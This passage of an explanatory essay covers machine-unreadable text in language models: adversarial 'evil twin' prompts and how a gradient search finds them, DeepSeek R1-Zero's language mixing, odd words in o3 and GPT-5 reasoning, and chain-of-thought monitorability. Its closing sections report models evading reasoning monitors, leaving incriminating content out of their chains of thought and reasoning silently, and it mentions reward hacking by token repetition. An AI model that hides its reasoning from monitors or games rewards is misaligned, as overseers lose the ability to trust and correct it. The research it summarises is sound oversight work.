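Real languages contain regular links between sound and meaning, such as the "gl" in "glitter", "gleam" and "glow". A model can learn these links from text without anything like hearing, so such an effect could be a learned association of the same general kind as the one behind Millière's Latin-looking names.

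Fraser's Stable Diffusion experiment also fits this explanation, because strings that looked more like real words produced more consistent images. But Fraser's averages measure consistency, so they don't show whether the images' subjects came from the words the strings resembled.

No one seems to have published a direct test of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" that replaces its tokens one at a time. Such a test would be fairly simple with an open CLIP encoder. The researcher would calculate

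Δ = cos(E(apo, plo, e, …), E(bird)) − average over s of cos(E(s, plo, e, …), E(bird))

Here E is the text embedding, the dots stand for the tokens of "vesrreaitais", and s is each of several hundred tokens substituted for "apo". If the similarity to "bird" is 0.70 with "apo" and averages 0.55 with the substitutes, Δ is 0.15, and "apo" has moved the phrase's embedding closer to that of "bird".

The researcher would have to repeat the calculation with "boat", "bread" and other nouns in place of "bird". If Δ were also 0.15 for those, "apo" would only have made the phrase more like an ordinary noun. The researcher should also enter the replacements for "apo" into the encoder as token numbers, not as respelled words, because the tokenizer might split a respelled word differently and change several tokens at once. To find which parts of the phrase matter, the researcher would repeat the procedure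 for "plo" and for each token of the second word.

Checking a positive result would require generating pictures, for example 100 from the original phrase and 100 from versions without "apo" or "plo". A negative result would not rule out the explanation for DALL-E 2, because its version of CLIP learned from more captioned pictures than the original CLIP, which used about 400 million. The additional captions may have given the same fragments different associations.

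## Unreadable text that language models do use

Researchers with access to a language model's weights can search for text that looks like nonsense to people but has a chosen effect on the model, instead of waiting for a string like "Apoploe vesrreaitais" to turn up by chance. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) did this for ordinary English requests in *Prompts have evil twins*. "Name two ways to aerate soil." became "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", and the model responded to both in much the same way. The string isn't a sentence in any language, though "aerate soil" is still readable and "két" is Hungarian for "two".

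### How the search works

A prompt makes some answers more probable and others less so. Two prompts therefore have the same effect on a model if they give every answer the same probability. Melamed and colleagues measured the difference as

d(p*, p) = E[ log P(answer | p*) − log P(answer | p) ]

Here p* is the original prompt, p is its replacement, and E is the average over answers that the model writes in response to p*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Sullivan and Koller also use to define language drift. It is zero only if the two prompts have the same effect on the model's answers.

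The researchers had the model write 100 answers to the original prompt and then looked for another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. The search starts from a string of tokens and repeats three steps:

1. For each position in the string, calculate which other tokens look most likely to raise the probability of the 100 answers. The calculation uses the same kind of slope that training uses to adjust weights, but the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes.
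2. Try out a sample of these replacements, each of which changes a single token.
3. Keep the replacement that works best.

This procedure doesn't favour English. The search can use any of the model's tokens, including pieces of Russian words and computer code, and it keeps whatever works.

The soil string had a distance of 3.7 from the original. The researchers also showed GPT-4 the 100 answers and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is readable but had a distance of 19.4, perhaps because it doesn't ask for two ways. For a 100-token answer, a distance of 3.7 means that each token is on average about 4 per cent less probable than with the original prompt, and a distance of 19.4 means about 18 per cent less probable.

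A search that started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt found a string closer to the original than the guess was for 92 of 100 prompts. A search that started from arbitrary tokens did so for only 54. Many of the best strings are therefore English prompts that the search has garbled, which helps explain the readable words in them.

### Whether the strings work in other models

Melamed and colleagues found their 100 strings with Vicuna, a small open model, then entered them into other models. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 (doesn't answer the original request at all) to 3 (answers it faithfully).

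| Model | Strings with the top grade | Strings with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B | 71 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

A string that exploited a quirk of Vicuna's weights would probably not work in Gemini. But the models may have inferred the meaning from readable words such as "aerate soil" alone. To test whether the other fragments mattered, the researchers replaced single tokens with a marker for "unknown". This generally changed the output more for the strings than for the English prompts, so the other fragments do contribute.

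Shuffling the tokens disrupted the strings less than the English prompts in three model families and more in Mistral, with no clear difference in Vicuna. Where order matters little, the string works more like a collection of hints than a sentence. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) also cites an analysis in which machine-made prompts and comparable natural text often took different paths through a network, so a string can produce the right answer without the network processing it as misspelled English.

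Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, measured how much of the effect comes from recognisable words. Their search looked for a string x from which models could reconstruct an English sentence S, by maximising

Σ log P_M(S | x)

where the sum runs over two models M, Mistral and Vicuna. It started with the words of the sentence in random order, with exclamation marks inserted, and changed one token at a time. Because the two models cut text into different tokens, a change had to be useful to both.

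The researchers then gave the strings to models as background information and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other set contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. In one, Carly collects seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with 14. All three numbers are still in the unreadable version, but the model has to work out which of them to multiply. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search.

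| Form of the passage | Questions about invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| String found by the search | 80% | 54% |

Recognisable words account for much of the effect, since the models could already answer about half of the factual questions from shuffled text. The search added 26 or 27 percentage points in each column, so the strings also preserve some of the information that shuffling destroys. They lose more of it for arithmetic, where the relations between the parts matter more.

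A second experiment is less convincing. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 training examples, each an instruction with an answer, and replaced the instructions with unreadable versions. Models trained on these did about as well as models trained on the English instructions, winning 49.7 per cent of direct comparisons on average. But good instructions may not have been necessary. On one set of common-sense questions, the smallest of the three models scored 53 per cent after training with English instructions, 58 per cent with unreadable ones and 60 per cent with none. English instructions did best only in the largest model, which scored 75 per cent with them, 69 per cent with unreadable ones and 67 per cent with random tokens.

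The strings in both studies have a fairly stable effect, which carries over to other models and, in Duan's case, to new questions. A search program wrote the strings and the models only processed them, so they aren't a code shared between models, and no model produced them to hide something from people. They most resemble adversarial inputs that happen to preserve the content of an English text, probably in part because of token associations like those that may link "Apoploe" with birds.

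### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In other cases, the model writes the strange text itself. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model uses its own working as input.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and a required layout, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, reports that the model reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. The paper attributes the mixing to the underlying model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially English and Chinese. As with the 2017 bots, the reward for a correct result didn't depend on the language used to reach it.

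The company addressed this in the next model, R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, DeepSeek first trained on a large collection of worked examples, some of which came from R1-Zero and had been corrected by people. It then trained for reward again and added a reward for staying in one language. That reward is the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language:

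r_language = (words in the intended language) / (all words)

A language-consistency reward for English is the fraction of words that are English, so 180 English words out of 200 earn 0.9. It doesn't measure grammar or sense, so "to me to me to me to me" would receive the full 1.0. The reward can keep Chinese out of English reasoning, but it can't stop English words from losing their usual meaning.

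The added reward made the text more readable but caused what DeepSeek described as "a slight degradation in the model's performance," as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the steps of the project. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, by contrast, constraints on the English improved the results. The results may differ because R1-Zero's reasoning only had to be useful to the model itself, whereas a message in the game had to be useful to a second agent that was still learning.

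Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing languages always counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. Someone who reads both English and Chinese can follow a sentence that switches between them, because the words keep their ordinary meanings. The mixing made R1-Zero's reasoning inconvenient to read, but there is no sign that it hid anything.

### The penalty for straying from the original model

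A more general restraint compares the model with its own earlier state. The developers keep a frozen copy from before the reward training and subtract a penalty when the new model's text becomes too improbable for the copy. In a common version, training maximises

E[ r − β · log( π(z | x) / π₀(z | x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, z is the text the model writes, r is its reward, π is the current model, π₀ is the frozen copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.

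Suppose the current model writes "overshadow" with a probability of 0.5 at a point where the copy gives it only 0.005. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. If β is 0.01, the penalty for the word is 0.046. That is small compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so a few such words can remain if they help at all. Twenty of them would bring a penalty of 0.92, which would cancel most of the reward.

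The penalty also discourages models from exploiting a faulty reward. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2022 experiment in which models learned to repeat a single token because a program that rated the sentiment of their text gave the repetition high scores. The frozen copy would assign a very low probability to a long run of one token, so the penalty would be large.

However, the penalty keeps a model close to its original version, which doesn't necessarily keep it readable. If the original version tends to mix English and Chinese, the penalty for mixing them is small. Sullivan and Koller instead measure drift from human text, and prove that limiting this drift also limits reward. They illustrate the conflict with problems that people usually get wrong. If a model writes the reasoning a person would write but then gives the correct answer, the reasoning no longer leads to the answer as a human reader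 would expect, so its meaning for the model has changed even though the wording has not. It is unknown how much reward a model has to give up in practice, because the proof doesn't quantify the trade-off and the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

### Odd words in o3 and GPT-5

Some of OpenAI's models write reasoning that is stranger than a mixture of languages. In its reasoning, o3, a model from 2025, kept using words such as "overshadow" and "illusions" where their dictionary meanings make little sense. The later GPT-5 used some of the same words. Testing of GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, brought to light a passage that alternates between remarks about writing code and fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". It also has quotation marks where one would expect a word. The passage is an extreme example, and most of the model's reasoning was easier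 to follow.

Random errors would be unlikely to produce the same few words repeatedly, so this vocabulary isn't just noise. But a word can recur without meaning anything in particular, as "um" does in speech. Text like this has three main explanations.

One possibility is that the word is a useful shorthand. "Overshadow" might stand for a step such as checking whether one part of a program interferes with another, much as a person uses an abbreviation in private notes. Language models can read compressed text. Sullivan and Koller describe work from 2026 in which researchers used prompts alone to get models to shorten text into a form that people couldn't read but models could still read with little loss.

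The odd words may also be left over from early training. As with the 2017 bots, the reward strengthens useful and useless tokens alike. If "overshadow" appeared in enough successful attempts early on, the model could keep using it, and the reward would do little to remove it as long as it did no harm.

The third possibility is faulty sampling. A model chooses each token partly at random, and with unsuitable settings it will sometimes choose a very improbable one. The next token continues from text that contains this mistake, so one bad choice can lead to a whole passage of nonsense. In that case, the gibberish would come from how somebody ran the model, not from anything it had learned to write.

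According to Sullivan and Koller's summary of Jose (2025), frontier models sometimes wrote illegible text in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning, and their performance fell considerably when Jose removed the illegible parts. This is the best evidence that models use such text. But besides removing a possible code, deleting a passage also removes any numbers or readable words in it and, like deleting a message between two agents, leaves the model with an unfamiliar kind of input.

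Jose also had models attempt the same questions repeatedly and found no correlation between how readable an attempt was and whether it succeeded. Less readable attempts should have been right more often if the strange text gave models an advantage over plain English, and usually less often if it came from sampling that had gone wrong. The result best fits the explanation that the strange text is a leftover, but it is also compatible with a shorthand that works exactly as well as English.

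Replacing words would distinguish the explanations better than deleting words. A researcher could stop a model after it writes "overshadow", replace the word and let the model continue. If the word is a shorthand, a random replacement should lower accuracy, while a plain English phrase with the right meaning should not. If the word is a leftover, neither replacement should affect accuracy much. To test for damaged sampling, the researcher would run the same model with less randomness and see whether the gibberish disappears. Because the same model writes and reads the text, the tests would measure causal influence much as swapping messages between two agents does.

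Even a working shorthand of this kind would differ from a secret language. Its only established reader is the model that wrote it, so no second party has to agree on what the words mean, and the recurring words have no known stable meanings. A model rewarded only for correct answers can also write unreadable notes without trying to stop anyone from reading them.

### Separate training runs, separate dialects

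If reward training led every model towards the same strange vocabulary, other models might be able to read it even when people couldn't. Sullivan and Koller tested this on three small open models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using school mathematics problems. For each model, they did five training runs that rewarded correct answers and five that trained it to imitate written solutions.

They then cut each model's reasoning off at different points and asked three other language models, which didn't see the question, to guess the answer the reasoning was leading to. A guess counted as correct if it matched the first model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. Llama scored −0.24, Gemma −0.17 and Qwen 0.02 on a summary measure where negative numbers mean that reasoning trained by reward was harder to follow than reasoning trained by imitation.

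A plausible explanation for the exception is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training. Its first answer was right 41 per cent of the time, but it then invented further questions and answered those. Only its last answer counted, so much of what it had to learn was to stop after the first. Llama and Gemma got at most 6 per cent of their first answers right, so they had to find new ways of solving the problems. Sullivan and Koller propose that drift is a side effect of finding new methods.

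In another test, versions of the same model from the other four training runs read the reasoning. Llama and Gemma models trained by reward were worse at following each other's reasoning than those trained by imitation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning drifted differently in each run, so even a model with the same origin and the same training problems may be a poor interpreter. Reward training may instead have made these models worse at reading any reasoning. Having them read the clearer text of the imitation-trained models would show whether it did.

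These models are very small by current standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and their drift was mild. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which is an ordinary mistake in readable English, unlike "Ear illusions".

Large models can also develop a recognisable style that people can still read. Users of Anthropic's Claude models complain about "Claudish", and someone has built a translator for it. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. A programmer can probably work this out, and the translator can put it into plain English because the words have consistent meanings.

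### Whether current models are becoming harder to read

Readable reasoning matters to developers because they use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe this monitoring as effective but possibly fragile. They followed two of OpenAI's large training runs and found no substantial decline in monitorability on average. On some tasks that needed little reasoning, though, the text became shorter during training, so the monitor had less to examine.

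A model could also evade a monitor by choosing what to write in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had difficulty controlling their written reasoning, even when told that somebody was monitoring it. Larger models controlled it better, but control became harder as the reasoning grew longer.

By September, OpenAI was reporting in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the new model was better at controlling its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write down incriminating information. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could judge the model from its reasoning.

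OpenAI looked for steganography, in which ordinary-seeming text contains a hidden message, and found no evidence of it. Most of the evasion came from tests in which the researchers had told Astra to avoid the monitor. The model could do so partly by leaving things out of its reasoning, which can still be in ordinary English, so the evasion doesn't mean that Astra writes in code.

Models may also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A monitor that reads only text can't detect a step that happens entirely within the model's network,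 even if the model writes the other steps clearly.

The institute also instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models omit content without being asked.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the two abilities to different parts of training. Models that predict ordinary text better are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. Reward training and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve, but calls both abilities imperfect measures of how hard it is to monitor.

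AISI's own tests gave similar results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. These results concern how much a monitor can learn from a model, which can decline even if every sentence remains readable. They don't measure whether words like "overshadow" are becoming more common.
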